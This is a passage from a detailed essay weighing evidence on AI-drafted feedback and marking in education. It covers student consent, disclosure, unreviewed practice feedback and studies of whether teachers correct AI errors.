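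Under an opt-out, the AI processes the work of every student who says nothing, whereas a prior-consent rule excludes that work. Exeter requires "explicit and informed consent" for approved pilots. The University of Bristol's *Can I use AI to generate feedback on students’ assessments?* tells staff to "discuss, explain, and agree" any use of AI for feedback with students, but a class discussion doesn't establish that each student has agreed. Consent must also be freely given, and a student may hesitate to refuse the person who marks her work.

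In *Get students on board with AI for marking and feedback*, published in Times Higher Education, Fischer (2025) of Warwick Business School and her co-authors propose a trial that largely avoids this pressure. They suggested it after students on one course reacted very negatively to the idea of AI in marking. Teachers first mark the work and return marks and comments as usual. Students can then opt in to additional AI feedback, which the assessor checks for accuracy and relevance. Those who take part compare the human and AI comments and report what they thought, and their marks do not change.

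Students who decline still get all their usual feedback, so consent means more than it would if refusing delayed that feedback. The trial can't save any time, because the assessor does all the usual work and then checks the AI's. It suits an institution that wants to learn whether AI comments add anything. But the volunteers will probably be friendlier to AI than their classmates, so their approval wouldn't show that the whole class would accept it.

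### When the teacher agrees with the AI

Suppose the teacher reads the eyewitness essay and decides that its conclusion goes too far. He then opens the AI's draft feedback, finds the same criticism in words he can't improve, and keeps it. The label "Drafted by AI" would be true of the wording, but the student might think that software had judged her conclusion and that her teacher had no view of it. The label would then mislead her about whether he stands behind the criticism, which is what she most needs to know.

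This objection is reasonable because a bare AI label would hide the judgement that some teachers already put into AI-assisted feedback. Daka describes Thrishantha Nanayakkara, a professor at Imperial, who reads each report and makes the judgements himself. He records about ten minutes of spoken observations, has ChatGPT organise them into written feedback, and then checks that the result matches what he meant.

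Supporters of disclosure can concede this and still hold that students should be told. Swanson's student formed a false belief without any label to mislead him. The objection shows that a notice should cover the teacher's part as well as the AI's. The teacher in the eyewitness essay example could write that he had read the essay and reached this view himself, and that AI supplied the wording. Nanayakkara could say that he dictated his comments and ChatGPT arranged them.

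A disclosure exemption for comments that the teacher has fully adopted would also be hard to apply. A teacher who approved the AI's draft after a glance could claim the exemption as easily as one who had read the essay twice, and the student couldn't tell which the teacher had done. Even a conscientious teacher may not know whether he qualifies, because if he saw the AI's criticism before he finished reading the essay, he can't be sure he would have made it himself. And whether he agrees with the comment doesn't affect whether he had permission to upload the essay.

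Some of the professors Hill contacted gave a different reason for keeping quiet, that students are sceptical of AI. They may be right about the reaction. Minnesota cites an experiment in which learners spent longer on later assignments if they thought a person had written their feedback than if they were told that the same feedback came from AI. But this objection depends on the label being accurate and on students acting on it. A teacher who keeps quiet for this reason is asking students for more trust than he expects they would give if they knew how he had written their comments.

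## The case for feedback sent straight to students, with a teacher on call

For practice work, some institutions and researchers accept AI feedback that no teacher has seen. A student who is revising a draft or fixing a program gains most from comments that arrive while she is still working on it, and a teacher's check could delay them by days. A mistake in the feedback also does less harm when no mark depends on the work. She can try the advice and drop it if it doesn't help. Her teacher remains available if she gets stuck or thinks a comment is wrong.

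NCFE's rules leave room for sending AI feedback straight to students in formative assessment, and Levine and colleagues would accept their best model for mathematics practice problems, with a warning about mistakes. A teacher with 120 students can't comment on every practice paragraph, so without unreviewed AI comments, students would often get none. But direct feedback leaves students to catch the errors, and they may have asked for feedback because they don't yet know the subject well.

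### What students value in each source

Many students already get AI feedback without a teacher's involvement. In *Comparing Generative AI and teacher feedback*, Henderson, Bearman and colleagues (2025) analysed survey responses from 6,960 students at four Australian universities and found that about half had asked a generative AI tool for feedback. The share among all students is probably lower, because these respondents had all reported using AI for their studies, according to Student Voice's *Students use Generative AI for feedback, but trust teachers more*. The response rate was 5%, according to FE News' *AI or Teacher Feedback*, so people with strong views about AI may be over-represented.

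Students who had used AI for feedback found it about as helpful as their teachers' feedback but trusted it much less. De Mello Heredia, one of the researchers, reports in *Uni students are using AI to 'ask stupid questions'* that 84% rated AI feedback helpful and 82% said the same of teachers' feedback, while 60% rated AI feedback trustworthy, compared with 90% for teachers' feedback. Henderson and colleagues nonetheless conclude that students found teachers more helpful overall, apparently because more students gave teachers the top rating.

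Students valued AI feedback because it was quick, easy to understand and available at any hour, in any quantity. They also felt that asking for it was less risky. One student told the researchers that AI let them "ask stupid questions that I'm too ashamed to ask my teacher". Having teachers review feedback before students see it could remove this benefit, since a student who fears looking foolish may not want her teacher to read every question and draft.

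Students trusted teachers more for their knowledge than for their manner. They doubted that AI was reliable or that it understood their discipline and assignment. *GenAI vs teachers who do students trust for feedback* (Buckingham Shum and Girdler, 2025) contrasts AI's long descriptions with teachers' ability to identify the specific problems to fix.

A student who finds AI useful but doubts it has roughly the attitude that direct feedback requires. But she can't tell from general doubt alone which comment is wrong. The survey also dates from August to October 2024, when few students had tried AI tools that drew on their own course materials, as Buckingham Shum and Girdler point out. Students might trust such tools more, perhaps with good reason.

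The survey also gives universities a reason to supply direct feedback themselves. Among respondents who had not used AI for feedback, 28% didn't know they could. De Mello Heredia sees a possible inequity, because only students who know about AI feedback can get help at any time.

### Whether students' work improves as much

Ratings don't show whether students learn from the comments. In *Teacher, peer, or AI?*, a field experiment published in 2025, Weidlich, Gotsch and colleagues measured how students' work changed after feedback. Ninety students on an education course at the University of Zurich wrote a short academic text and revised it after feedback from a teacher, a fellow student or a customised GPT-4 that had the lecture slides, readings and marking criteria. The researchers assigned the source at random and didn't tell students which one they had, because knowing can change how students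 rate feedback.

Four coders scored both versions of each text. After adjustment for first-version scores, texts revised with a teacher's feedback averaged 3.04 out of 4 for argumentation, against 2.59 with AI feedback. The gap was 0.82 standard deviations (Cohen's d), which researchers conventionally call large. Texts revised with feedback from teachers (d = 0.63) or fellow students (d = 0.65) also scored higher than those revised with AI feedback on formal quality, which includes referencing and spelling. The three feedback sources did not differ significantly on the accuracy and coverage of content, but the sample was too small to detect modest differences.

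Nobody appears to have screened the AI's comments, so the experiment tested what a student would receive directly. A researcher anonymised each text, pasted it into the system and copied the output into a standard template, and the paper describes no check on the content. However, all students waited seven days for their feedback, so the experiment didn't measure the benefit of getting AI feedback sooner. Teachers also had about 30 minutes for each text, which is generous for practice work. The result is good evidence that a teacher with time gives better advice on argument than GPT-4 did, but it doesn't show that a student should prefer a teacher's comments in a week to the AI's on the same day.

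In *Artificial intelligence and feedback in university education*, Grion, Doria and colleagues (2026) found no significant difference between AI and teacher feedback. The study took place on a course for future primary school teachers at the University of Padua. The researchers randomly assigned 47 groups, most with four or five students, to feedback from OpenAI's o4-mini, DeepSeek R1 or two instructors working together. Both models could retrieve the course materials and the rubric, which the students had helped to write. The paper doesn't mention anyone screening the AI's comments either.

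The same two instructors scored every project out of 30, without knowing which feedback a group had received or whether they were reading the first or the revised version. The average rose from 23.8 for first versions to 27.7 for revised ones. Final scores averaged 28.0 with DeepSeek R1, 27.7 with o4-mini and 27.4 with the instructors (p = 0.384), and the source of feedback accounted for only about 4% of the variation in ranks. Grion and colleagues also tested whether the sources were equivalent, defined in advance as differing by no more than one point. o4-mini met this standard, but DeepSeek R1 met only the weaker one of being no more than one point worse than the instructors.

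These results are less reassuring than they look. 91% of the groups finished with at least 27 points, which left little room on the scale for one kind of feedback to produce much higher scores than the other. The groups' raw gains are also inconclusive, since the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the instructors and o4-mini ran from 4.5 points in one direction to 5 in the other. Every group received feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from having another week or another try. Grion and colleagues attribute much of the success to the course's explicit criteria and examples, and don't claim that AI and teacher feedback are interchangeable in general.

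The Zurich experiment therefore provides stronger evidence on argumentation, where its scores left room for improvement. Both experiments were small, and companies have since replaced all three models. The wider literature is also mixed. *Assessing the Impact and Underlying Pathways of Sequenced AI feedback* (2026) cites studies in which students did at least as well with AI feedback as with human feedback, and one in which they did worse. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) points out that much of the favourable evidence compares AI with novices or with no feedback. Such comparisons can't show that AI matches an expert teacher, but they are relevant to practice work that no teacher would have commented on. Weidlich and colleagues cite one study in which AI feedback improved both revisions and motivation compared with no feedback.

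### How a student passes a problem to an instructor

The teacher's availability can be an informal promise or part of the software. Phung, Brooks and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, built it into the software for a four-week online Python programming course with 82 students at the University of Michigan. Before students could request AI hints, they had to agree to a notice that the hints might be wrong.

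1. A student who is stuck clicks a button for help with planning a solution, finding a bug or improving her code. She can add a note about the difficulty.
2. If she has asked about a bug, the system runs her program and has GPT-4o write a corrected version. It then has GPT-4o use both to write a hint about one mistake. The hint arrives in about 20 seconds.
3. She rates the hint as helpful or unhelpful.
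4. If she chooses "unhelpful", she can send the problem to an instructor and explain what she still doesn't understand. The instructor doesn't see her name, and the system warns her that a reply may take 24 hours.
5. The instructor sees her code, her notes and the failed hint, and writes a reply. The system emails her when it is ready.

The 71 students requested 673 hints and rated 146 (22%) unhelpful. Nine students escalated 16 of these to the instructor, all about bugs. Replies took 13.5 hours on average, mostly because the instructor was offline. After opening a request, the instructor took about 18 minutes to reply, which added up to less than five hours for the whole course. Students kept working on their code while they waited, but solved the problem before the reply arrived in only a quarter of the cases.

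These figures show that escalation can require little work from a teacher, but not that students got the help they needed. Students did not escalate 130 unhelpful hints. Some may have solved the problem alone or asked for another hint, while others may have decided that an answer the next day would come too late. If so, teachers had little to do partly because their replies were slow. Phung and colleagues did not measure the arrangement's effect on learning, and most students ended with full marks anyway because they could resubmit their assignments.

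Many of the instructor's replies were also weak. One of the researchers, an experienced Python teacher, judged only seven of the 16 to be of high quality. The others were incorrect, uninformative, unclear or aimed at the wrong problem. Seven of the replies followed an incorrect AI hint, and six of those fell short. Sixteen replies from one instructor, assessed by one person, are far too few to estimate how often instructors fail. The instructor knew that students had rejected the hints, so undue faith in the AI probably doesn't explain the weak replies. Students may escalate the problems that are hard for everyone, in which case a teacher on call needs time to work through the code and a way to ask the student questions. The Michigan instructor didn't know whether the system allowed a follow-up conversation, or whether any of the replies had helped.

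### Can students tell when a comment is wrong?

Programming suits escalation because a student can run her code. If she follows a hint and the program still fails, she has some evidence that the hint was wrong, even if she doesn't understand why. Phung and colleagues found that among the nine Michigan students who used escalation, 54% of unhelpful hints that were incorrect led to a request for the instructor, a higher share than for hints with other faults. But they report no check on the accuracy of the 527 hints that students did not rate as unhelpful, so a wrong hint that satisfied a student would not appear in their figures.

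Students have more trouble when they must judge a comment by reading it. *Prompt-Based Cost-Effective Evaluation and Operation of ChatGPT* (2025) describes a test in which programming students decided whether GPT-4 feedback pointed to real errors in four programs. Each piece of feedback was either entirely correct or entirely incorrect, but some students accepted certain statements in a piece and rejected others. Others distrusted feedback because it was confusing or contained no code, though neither shows that a comment is false.

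*Beyond Correctness* (2025), a paper on AI feedback in statistics teaching, cites research in which feedback that called wrong answers right harmed students, who found such errors harder to detect. A student has a reason to check a criticism, if only to avoid extra work. But if the AI praises a paragraph in which she has misdescribed a famous experiment, she has no reason to question the praise or ask her teacher about it.

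This can matter even when errors are uncommon. In *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), 70 students took a mock statistics exam and received AI feedback from a model that had the correct answers. The researchers found errors in 167 of 2,389 comments (7%), counting as an error anything that might confuse, distract or mislead a student. Students received an average of about 34 comments each, so a typical student would have had to notice two or three bad ones.

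Students seem to notice differences in quality. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* cites a study in which students who didn't know the source rejected more than 40% of AI comments on their academic writing, but fewer than 20% of instructors' comments. But students may also reject good advice because it is unwelcome. In the Zurich experiment, students rated AI feedback as fairer than the teachers' (8.5 against 6.7 on a ten-point scale), although the teachers' comments improved their arguments more. An "unhelpful" button might have drawn more complaints about the teachers' feedback than about the AI's.

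The evidence on weaker students is thinner and mostly indirect. *Students' Perceptions to a Large Language Model's Generated Feedback and Scores* (2025) compared students who answered a multiple-choice question correctly with students who got it wrong. Both groups wrote an argument for their answer, received AI feedback on it and rated that feedback about equally. The paper treats this as promising, and it would be if the feedback was equally good for both groups. But students who misunderstood the question may have been unable to recognise poor feedback, and ratings alone can't rule that out.

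Center for Assessment's *Evaluating Generative AI Feedback in Classroom Assessment*, a synthesis of earlier research, reports concerns about students with less prior knowledge, lower language proficiency or a weaker ability to monitor their own understanding. These are plausible reasons to expect more missed errors, but a school can't tell from them how many more. Weaker students also may not be the ones who gain most from a teacher. In the Zurich experiment, teachers' advantage over AI on argumentation disappeared among students with less productive attitudes to feedback. Attitudes are different from ability, but a student who makes little use of anyone's comments may not benefit much from better ones.

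Escalation also requires the student to approach a teacher, and some students use AI to avoid doing that. Anonymity should help, though only nine of the 71 Michigan students who requested hints ever escalated one. A school could rely less on complaints by giving students a way to check the AI's feedback, such as a test for their code or a worked solution beside the comment. Essays rarely allow such a check, so a teacher could read a sample of the essay comments that nobody escalated, including the favourable ones, and correct any recurring mistake with the whole class.

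## The case that review cannot make AI judgement acceptable

Some academics object to AI feedback even when a teacher checks every comment before release. They think a comment on an essay is valuable because somebody read the essay and formed an opinion of it, and that a teacher can't supply that opinion by approving an AI's draft. On this view, AI should not be used to judge students' work, or should be used only after a person has judged it.

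This objection still allows some uses of AI. In *What We Give Up When We Let AI Decide*, Watkins distinguishes between automating the logistics of marking and automating the judgement. His example of logistics is Gradescope, software that scans handwritten mathematics and organises the answers for a lecturer to grade. He argues that generative AI does the thinking as well. Most of the critics would also accept some AI in feedback, but their objections lead to different limits on it.

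### Feedback from someone who has read the work

In *Understanding the place and value of GenAI feedback*, Corbin, Tai and Flenady (2025) argue that effective feedback depends on recognition between teacher and student. In philosophy, recognition means roughly that each treats the other as a person whose judgement and effort count. A student may value praise for her argument because it comes from a teacher she respects, who took it seriously. The same words from a chatbot would lack that meaning. The paper's argument doesn't exclude AI from all feedback. Deakin University's *CRADLE Suggests Feedback and GenAI* (2025) describes the paper as exploring why some types of feedback matter more than others.

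Winstone, Gravett and colleagues (2026), in *The care-full craft of feedback in an age of generative AI*, object to treating feedback as a product. Naomi Winstone, a professor of educational psychology at the University of Surrey, says in Times Higher Education's *Academics risk ‘losing craft of feedback’ if outsourced to AI* (2026) that researchers have presented feedback as a process for about 20 years. Written comments are one part of that process, along with conversations in class, chats in the corridor and the teacher's thoughts about the student she is writing for. Winstone doubts that AI could ever replicate the psychological connection involved.

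Richard Copeland, a quality assurance manager at Hult International Business School in London, puts more weight on expertise. He argues that students come to university partly for their instructors' knowledge, and that feedback applies this knowledge directly to their learning. Students lose that if AI drafts the feedback "with minimal instructor-engagement". His wording does not rule out a lecturer reading the essay and reworking the AI's draft, and he asks for caution rather than a ban.

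The encouraging comment from Swanson's tool is a difficult case for the argument from relationship, because it helped a student even though no teacher had read it. But it may have helped only because the student thought a teacher had meant it. A school could then rely on this effect only if its students didn't know where their comments came from.

The argument is strongest against a teacher who approves the AI's comments without opening the essay. It is much weaker against one who reads the whole essay, agrees with the AI's criticism and tells the student so, because the student can then discuss the work with someone who has read it.

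### Approving a draft and judging an essay

When the psychology teacher reads the eyewitness essay without AI-drafted feedback, he has to work out its strengths, its faults and which fault matters most, whereas when he reviews a draft, he can just check whether anything in it is unacceptable. Suppose the draft says that the introduction is clear and the third paragraph needs more evidence. Both comments are true, so he approves them. Without the draft, he might have focused on the student's confusion between a witness's confidence and accuracy, which the AI didn't mention.

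Some evidence suggests that accurate AI comments can differ from a teacher's in this way. University of Michigan's *Roundup on Research* (2026) describes a study by Kashiha in which instructors and ChatGPT identified similar areas of student writing that needed feedback, but the instructors' comments were more targeted and gave clearer priorities. A reviewer who looked only for errors could approve all of ChatGPT's comments, and the student would not learn what the teacher thought they should fix first.

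Dickinson makes a related point about marks in Wonkhe. Once a marker has seen a number, he writes, it "becomes the default, and disagreeing with it becomes work". He cites two warnings from Ofqual's January 2026 working paper on AI in marking: people may check marks less well than they award them, and some arrangements let reviewers skip the thinking that marking requires. He also thinks universities could lose the protection that complaints law gives to academic judgement. Stephen Wheeler goes further on a personal page hosted by the University of Manchester. Drawing on the educational philosopher Gert Biesta, he argues that judging a student's work means attending to it, interpreting it and caring about it, and that automated assessment reduces this to what a computer can calculate.

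Approval can count as judgement, as it seems to in ordinary moderation. A moderator may see the first marker's comments before reading an essay, but if she reads it carefully and agrees, she has surely judged it. Ofqual's definition of an assessor also includes people who review marking. But a moderator reviews a judgement that another person has already made. When AI writes the draft, the reviewer is the only person who could have judged the work, and approval alone doesn't show whether they did.

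This objection is therefore mainly about the order of work, and parallel marking largely answers it. According to FE News' *New findings from Jisc highlight the benefits of a Collaborative Approach*, participants in Jisc's pilot with 38 UK colleges and universities found it hard to keep a person properly involved in practice, and identified parallel marking as one way to do it. Scottish Legal News' *AI grading risks ‘homogenised’ university marking, Cambridge study warns* reports that the OpRaise researchers see a role for AI as a "second pair of eyes" that catches errors and inconsistencies, while a human always decides the final mark.

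In Times Higher Education, Fischer and her co-authors propose an opt-in trial that also puts the teacher's judgement first. But they recommend this order "in the first instance", so they seem to see it as a cautious way to start, and might relax it if the trial went well. Someone who shares Wheeler's view of judgement would have no reason to relax it even then.

### The skill that review relies on

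Teachers can improve a poor comment only if they know what a good one looks like, and they learn this partly by marking. Winstone and colleagues warn that educators' feedback skills could stagnate if they hand the work to AI. Winstone told Times Higher Education that the promised gain in productivity is a "false economy", because universities also have to count what they lose.

A department could lose the ability to review AI drafts even if all its teachers review them well today. A lecturer who has marked essays for 20 years may notice at once that a draft has missed the essay's main confusion. A new colleague who has only ever approved drafts may not, and after enough retirements the department could have few people able to review properly. This could happen without anyone choosing it, because each decision to use AI would contribute only a little to the loss.

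The argument is a prediction, and testing it would mean following teachers for years. *The ethics of AI assessment*, published by No More Marking, a company that runs assessments for schools, reports that senior school staff worry about teachers losing the ability to mark essays, but its author doesn't mind de-skilling in some areas. The worry also supports a milder remedy than a ban. Teachers could mark some essays without AI every term, and new teachers could mark most of theirs that way. This would keep them in practice, although it is unclear how much practice a teacher needs.

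Winstone herself suggests that AI could analyse the feedback a student has received across a degree and pull out the main messages. Each module usually has a different lecturer, so none of them sees the whole record. If people wrote the original comments, they lose no practice in judging essays when AI is used this way.

### What students say when asked

Copeland cites studies from South Africa and South Korea in which students often distrusted AI as a grader. Other surveys have more mixed results, partly because their questions differ.

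*Student Generative AI Survey 2025* (Freeman, 2025) reports a December 2024 poll of 1,041 full-time UK undergraduates for the Higher Education Policy Institute, a think tank. The question, as presented in the report, was "Would you put in more or less effort for AI-assessed exams?" In response, 34% said they would put in more effort, 29% less and 27% the same, while 10% weren't sure. Students at the Russell Group of research-intensive universities were the most likely to say they would work less hard.

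These figures don't measure opposition. A student might work harder because she expects AI to be fairer than her lecturer, or because she fears it will miss anything subtle. The question was also about exams, and Freeman doesn't give separate results for AI marking alone and AI assisting an examiner.

Polls of the general public measure approval more directly. Tes reported a YouGov poll of 2,221 UK adults in which almost two-thirds opposed teachers using AI to mark coursework, while 31% opposed them using it for administration. People evidently distinguish between the two. But the respondents were not a sample of students, and "mark coursework" could mean anything from suggesting a comment to deciding the grade.

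The University of Michigan roundup cites two recent studies in which students valued feedback from instructors most. But a student who prefers her teacher's comments may also want the AI's.

Dickinson's objection to surveys that leave out human involvement applies to most of these results. He also wants students to consider whether AI could make marking more consistent, and what else a university could do with the money it spends on human markers. He writes that they need "a conversation, not boxes to tick". The surveys are therefore poor evidence against reviewed AI feedback, and equally poor evidence that students would accept it once somebody explained it to them.

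### A pilot in Washington state

One American teacher did have such a conversation, and it went badly for AI. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work*, studied 19 teachers who tried the grading tools on the Colleague AI platform. The teachers worked in four public school districts and one independent school around Puget Sound. Their students submitted 936 pieces of work in 33 classrooms. The teachers who described their classes in a survey taught grades 8 to 12.

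A grade 11 science teacher asked her students whether they would be OK with AI grading all their work, and "they all said no!" They wanted to know she was reading it. "They want me to see their jokes and emotions", she said, and they feared AI would be like a checklist. The teacher thought the AI's feedback was better than her own.

The students' objection is almost exactly the argument from relationship, though they had probably never read an article about it. If the teacher was right about the quality of the AI's feedback, better comments would not have answered their objection. But she had asked about AI grading *all* their work, and they could reject that while still accepting AI drafts that she had read and edited. They also thought the AI would be great for checking their work before they submitted it.

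Other teachers used the AI for first-pass comments. An engineering teacher compared it to a new teaching assistant whose feedback let students improve their work straight away, while the teacher still reviewed it and decided the grades. An English teacher said students loved the prospect of quick feedback, because hers usually took two to three weeks. Teachers trusted the scores less than the comments. The AI took off points for things that weren't in the rubric, and it scored some students out of 20 on an assessment worth 10.

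Another English teacher put the AI's feedback into a chatbot and asked for "one paragraph in teacher voice". Tian and colleagues describe this as adapting the feedback to the teacher's personal style. That may be right, if the teacher had read the work and agreed with the comments. But a student who wanted proof that her teacher had read her jokes could easily mistake the style for proof.

The study is small, and its evidence about students is limited. Only 13 of the 19 teachers returned the survey on how the tool had worked, so the 18% who called the AI's feedback incorrect or misleading amount to about two people. The teachers were volunteers and may have been friendlier to AI than their colleagues. The researchers had no direct contact with students, and they coded only two of the teachers' remarks as being about how students perceived AI feedback. The unanimous "no" is one teacher's account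 of what her students told her, and they may have found it awkward to tell the person who grades them that they would prefer AI.

### Late feedback, tired markers and routine corrections

Critics tend to compare AI feedback with an attentive teacher's comments, which many students don't get. Smith, in *Opening the Black Box*, describes further education students who take mock exams before resitting GCSE English or mathematics. They often wait days or weeks for feedback, and by then it is too late to use it. Prompt feedback from a person would be better, but it takes time. Times Higher Education's *Resisting the temptations of AI may be impossible for underpaid markers* quotes a union officer's estimate that a tutor needs about 13 minutes to read a 3,000-word essay once and five more to type 200 words of feedback without pausing to think. At that rate, 50 essays would take 15 hours.

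These delays strengthen the case for AI comments on practice work. They are a weaker reason to let AI replace a teacher's response to finished work, since a college could also set fewer assignments or pay for more marking time. Students may not use the feedback even if it comes quickly. In the Washington pilot, an average of 8.7% of students submitted work more than once, though some teachers allowed only one submission.

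Schools can also provide quick AI comments without replacing the teacher's. Watkins, in *The Dangers of using AI to Grade*, praises a Californian scheme called PAIRR, in which students review one another's drafts, ask an AI tool to review the same drafts, assess both sets of comments and then revise. The students know which comments came from AI and decide what to do with them.

Human markers are also inconsistent. A finance academic argues in Times Higher Education's *AI no substitute for human judgement?* that nobody can sustain full concentration through 100 exam scripts. No More Marking says that a GCSE English Literature candidate has only a 52% chance of getting their "true grade" from human marking. The figure is less alarming than it sounds, because a single mark can separate two grades, but it is still a serious problem for anyone who defends human judgement as accurate. William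 Kay of Cardiff University, who co-wrote the study of ChatGPT's marks for bioscience essays, told Times Higher Education that he had never questioned human responsibility for marking, although his paper notes how much human markers vary.

Variation between teachers does less damage to the argument from relationship, since a student may want her own teacher's opinion even if another teacher would disagree. Fatigue is a harder problem for the critics, because an exhausted marker who gives a script a stock comment hasn't attended to it in Wheeler's sense, even though no AI was involved. If students are owed attention, a rule against AI secures it only if teachers also have time to read their work.

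Routine corrections are the easiest feedback to hand over to AI. Few students would feel slighted if software told them that a reference lacked a date. *A Tripartite Feedback Framework for AI-Assisted Assessment of Complex Reports* (2026) accordingly separates feedback into comments on structure and presentation, checks on factual content, and critical evaluation. The argument from recognition is strongest for critical evaluation.

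But AI doesn't necessarily do routine tasks well. In the Zurich experiment, feedback from teachers and fellow students improved referencing, spelling and other formal qualities more than GPT-4's did. Someone also has to decide how many corrections a student can use. One language teacher in the Washington pilot, who said students found the AI's feedback a lot to take in, wanted a way to limit it to a few points. Choosing those points for a particular student requires some of the judgement that the critics want to leave to teachers.

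## Do teachers correct what the AI gets wrong?

Rules that allow AI drafts if teachers review them rely on teachers to catch enough of the mistakes. In the best test of this, which looked at marks, teachers left much of an obvious error uncorrected. When the mark was too harsh, they left slightly more of the error if they thought an AI had made it. For written comments, researchers know how often some teachers change AI drafts, but not how many mistakes those teachers miss.

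### A wrong mark with the answers beside it

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 working teachers in Greece a student's exercise in their own subject, already marked, wrongly, as 5 out of 10. A list beside the exercise showed which of its five answers were correct, so teachers could find the fair mark by counting. Four answers were correct in the harsh version, making the fair mark 8, and one was correct in the lenient version, making it 2. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the 5 came from either a colleague or an AI grading system, and then asked for the teacher's own mark.

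The main outcome was how far the teacher's mark was from the fair mark, whether above or below. A teacher who kept the 5 would be three points off.

| Suggested mark of 5 | Fair mark | Average distance, colleague label | Average distance, AI label | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.39 | 1.59 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient | 2 | 1.94 | 1.82 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

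News reports repeated the finding that teachers ended up 22% further from the fair mark when a harsh error was labelled as coming from AI rather than a colleague. The 22% is the difference of 0.30 points, adjusted for teachers' subject, county and personal characteristics, divided by the average distance of 1.39 points under the colleague label. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%. On either calculation, the label moved the average by less than a third of a point out of ten.

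The gaps that remained between teachers' marks and the fair mark under both labels are more worrying. Teachers who thought a colleague had been too harsh still finished 1.39 points from the fair mark on average, nearly half the original error, although they had a list showing which answers were right. For lenient errors, almost two-thirds of the gap remained. Some of this may be disagreement, since the fair mark gives all five answers equal credit and a teacher might not want to give anyone 2 out of 10, but that is unlikely to explain all of it.

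For lenient errors, the difference between labels was not statistically significant, but the confidence interval includes an effect as large as the one for harsh errors. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that the AI label affects how teachers handle lenient errors. A combined analysis found a significant difference between the label's effects in the two versions, which is some evidence that the label matters more for harsh errors.

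Every group saw the suggested mark of 5, so the experiment can't show how much that mark influenced teachers. Comparing these groups with teachers who marked the same exercise without a suggested mark would have measured anchoring directly and given some idea of how much parallel marking could help.

It is also unclear how firmly the researchers had planned the main finding. The experiment's registration, *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations* (Goulas and Megalokonomou, 2024), describes two groups of 300 teachers, one for each label. Its public text doesn't mention separating harsh errors from lenient ones, yet the 22% appears only after that separation. The final sample was more than twice as large as planned and the harsh result is statistically strong (p = 0.003), so it is unlikely to be pure chance. A replication by another team would still make it more convincing.

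### Why teachers kept the harsh mark

After giving their marks, teachers rated the original grader's ability, fairness, intentions and responsibility, and how well they understood the reasons for the mark. Goulas and colleagues then estimated how much of the AI label's effect on harsh errors each rating could account for. Perceived ability accounted for about 73% and perceived responsibility for about 47%. These shares were calculated separately and overlap, so they can't be added together. The researchers infer that teachers took strictness as a sign of competence and left the AI's low mark largely alone.

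This explanation doesn't fit the ratings well. Teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's even when the mark was harsh, though the gap was smaller than for lenient marks. If they thought the AI was less able, admiration for its ability can't easily explain why they deferred to it more. The paper also states that the AI label was associated with higher perceived competence, but doesn't reconcile this with the lower ratings. Teachers gave the ratings after marking, so some may have been justifying a decision they had already made. The researchers call this part of the analysis suggestive.

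Teachers' stated views on AI were a poor guide to their behaviour. Their willingness to let AI grade averaged about −1 on a scale from −5 to +5. Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that "distrust didn't make them more vigilant". Schools therefore can't assume that sceptical teachers will review AI drafts carefully.

The AI label had a clear effect on harsh errors among teachers under 51 (0.46 points), those with postgraduate degrees (0.44), humanities teachers (0.53) and those who rated themselves as good with technology (0.49). The effect was small and not significant among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science and mathematics teachers, and those less confident with technology. Megalokonomou concludes in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that the people promoting AI in schools may be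 the least likely to catch its errors.

That goes further than the data. The subgroup figures measure how much the label changed teachers' marks, so one group could be more sensitive to the label than another and still mark more accurately under both labels. The paper also warns that some of the confidence intervals overlap. A school would be making a mistake if it took reviewing away from its younger staff on this evidence.

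The experiment tested only marks, so no teacher read or edited a written comment. It also did the hardest part of the teachers' job, which is finding the relevant evidence in the student's work. The teacher marking the eyewitness essay has no list stating that the fourth paragraph deals properly with stress, so he has to remember or reread that paragraph to see that the AI's criticism is wrong. This suggests that teachers might miss more errors in comments than in marks.

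But there are reasons to expect the opposite. A teacher can check the claims in a comment against the essay, but a mark of 5 without an explanation includes no reasoning to check. The Greek teachers were also answering an online survey that took about seven minutes, and no real student would receive their mark. They might have taken more care over a pupil they knew, or less at the end of a pile of 60 scripts. Goulas and colleagues list student feedback among the tasks that still need testing.

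### What teachers do with draft comments

For comments, the most detailed record comes from Tutoria, a feedback platform used by teachers in Brazil. In *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback*, Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) compared 1,349 AI drafts with the comments that 117 teachers eventually sent. The data came from both controlled studies and ordinary classes. Students wrote short answers to questions on topics such as the periodic table and computer architecture. The teacher tagged each answer, or parts of it, as correct, partially correct or incorrect. A model then used those tags to draft a comment of about 43 words, which the teacher could send, edit or replace. The platform used GPT-4 at first and DeepSeek-V3 later, and the researchers didn't analyse the two separately.

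Teachers sent 1,050 of the drafts (77.8%) without changing a word. Of the 117 teachers, 57 never edited anything. Half changed fewer than 6% of their drafts, while the 10% who edited most changed about two-thirds or more. Teachers reviewed 11.5 drafts on average, but the number varied so much that a few heavy users probably account for a large share of the unedited drafts. Some of the 57 who never edited may have seen only two or three drafts, which would be too few to judge how often they edit.

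When teachers did edit, they mostly shortened the drafts, from 48 words to 41 on average, and usually kept much the same meaning. They were more likely to edit drafts that offered explanations or strategies than drafts that only indicated what was right or wrong. Among the distinct drafts they edited, 60% were mainly explanatory before editing and 48% were afterward. Borchers and colleagues describe these edits as compression more than correction.

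A few edits changed the judgement of the student's work. One AI draft began by congratulating a student, and the teacher replaced it with "That's a very generic and incomplete answer". Another teacher still told the student the answer was correct, but replaced the AI's praise with a warning about possible plagiarism. The researchers found these cases by reading examples and did not count how many edits fixed a mistake. A shorter comment is also not always better, since the teacher may have cut an explanation the student needed.

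Nobody measured how good the drafts were, so teachers may have sent them without checking, or may have checked them and rightly left them alone. There is some reason to think that many of the drafts were sound. The questions were short, and the teacher had already told the model whether the answer was right, which should prevent the worst kind of mistake. Tagging also required the teacher to look at the student's work before the model wrote the draft. A lecturer who opens an AI's comments on a 2,000-word essay may not have read the essay or given the AI any judgement of it.

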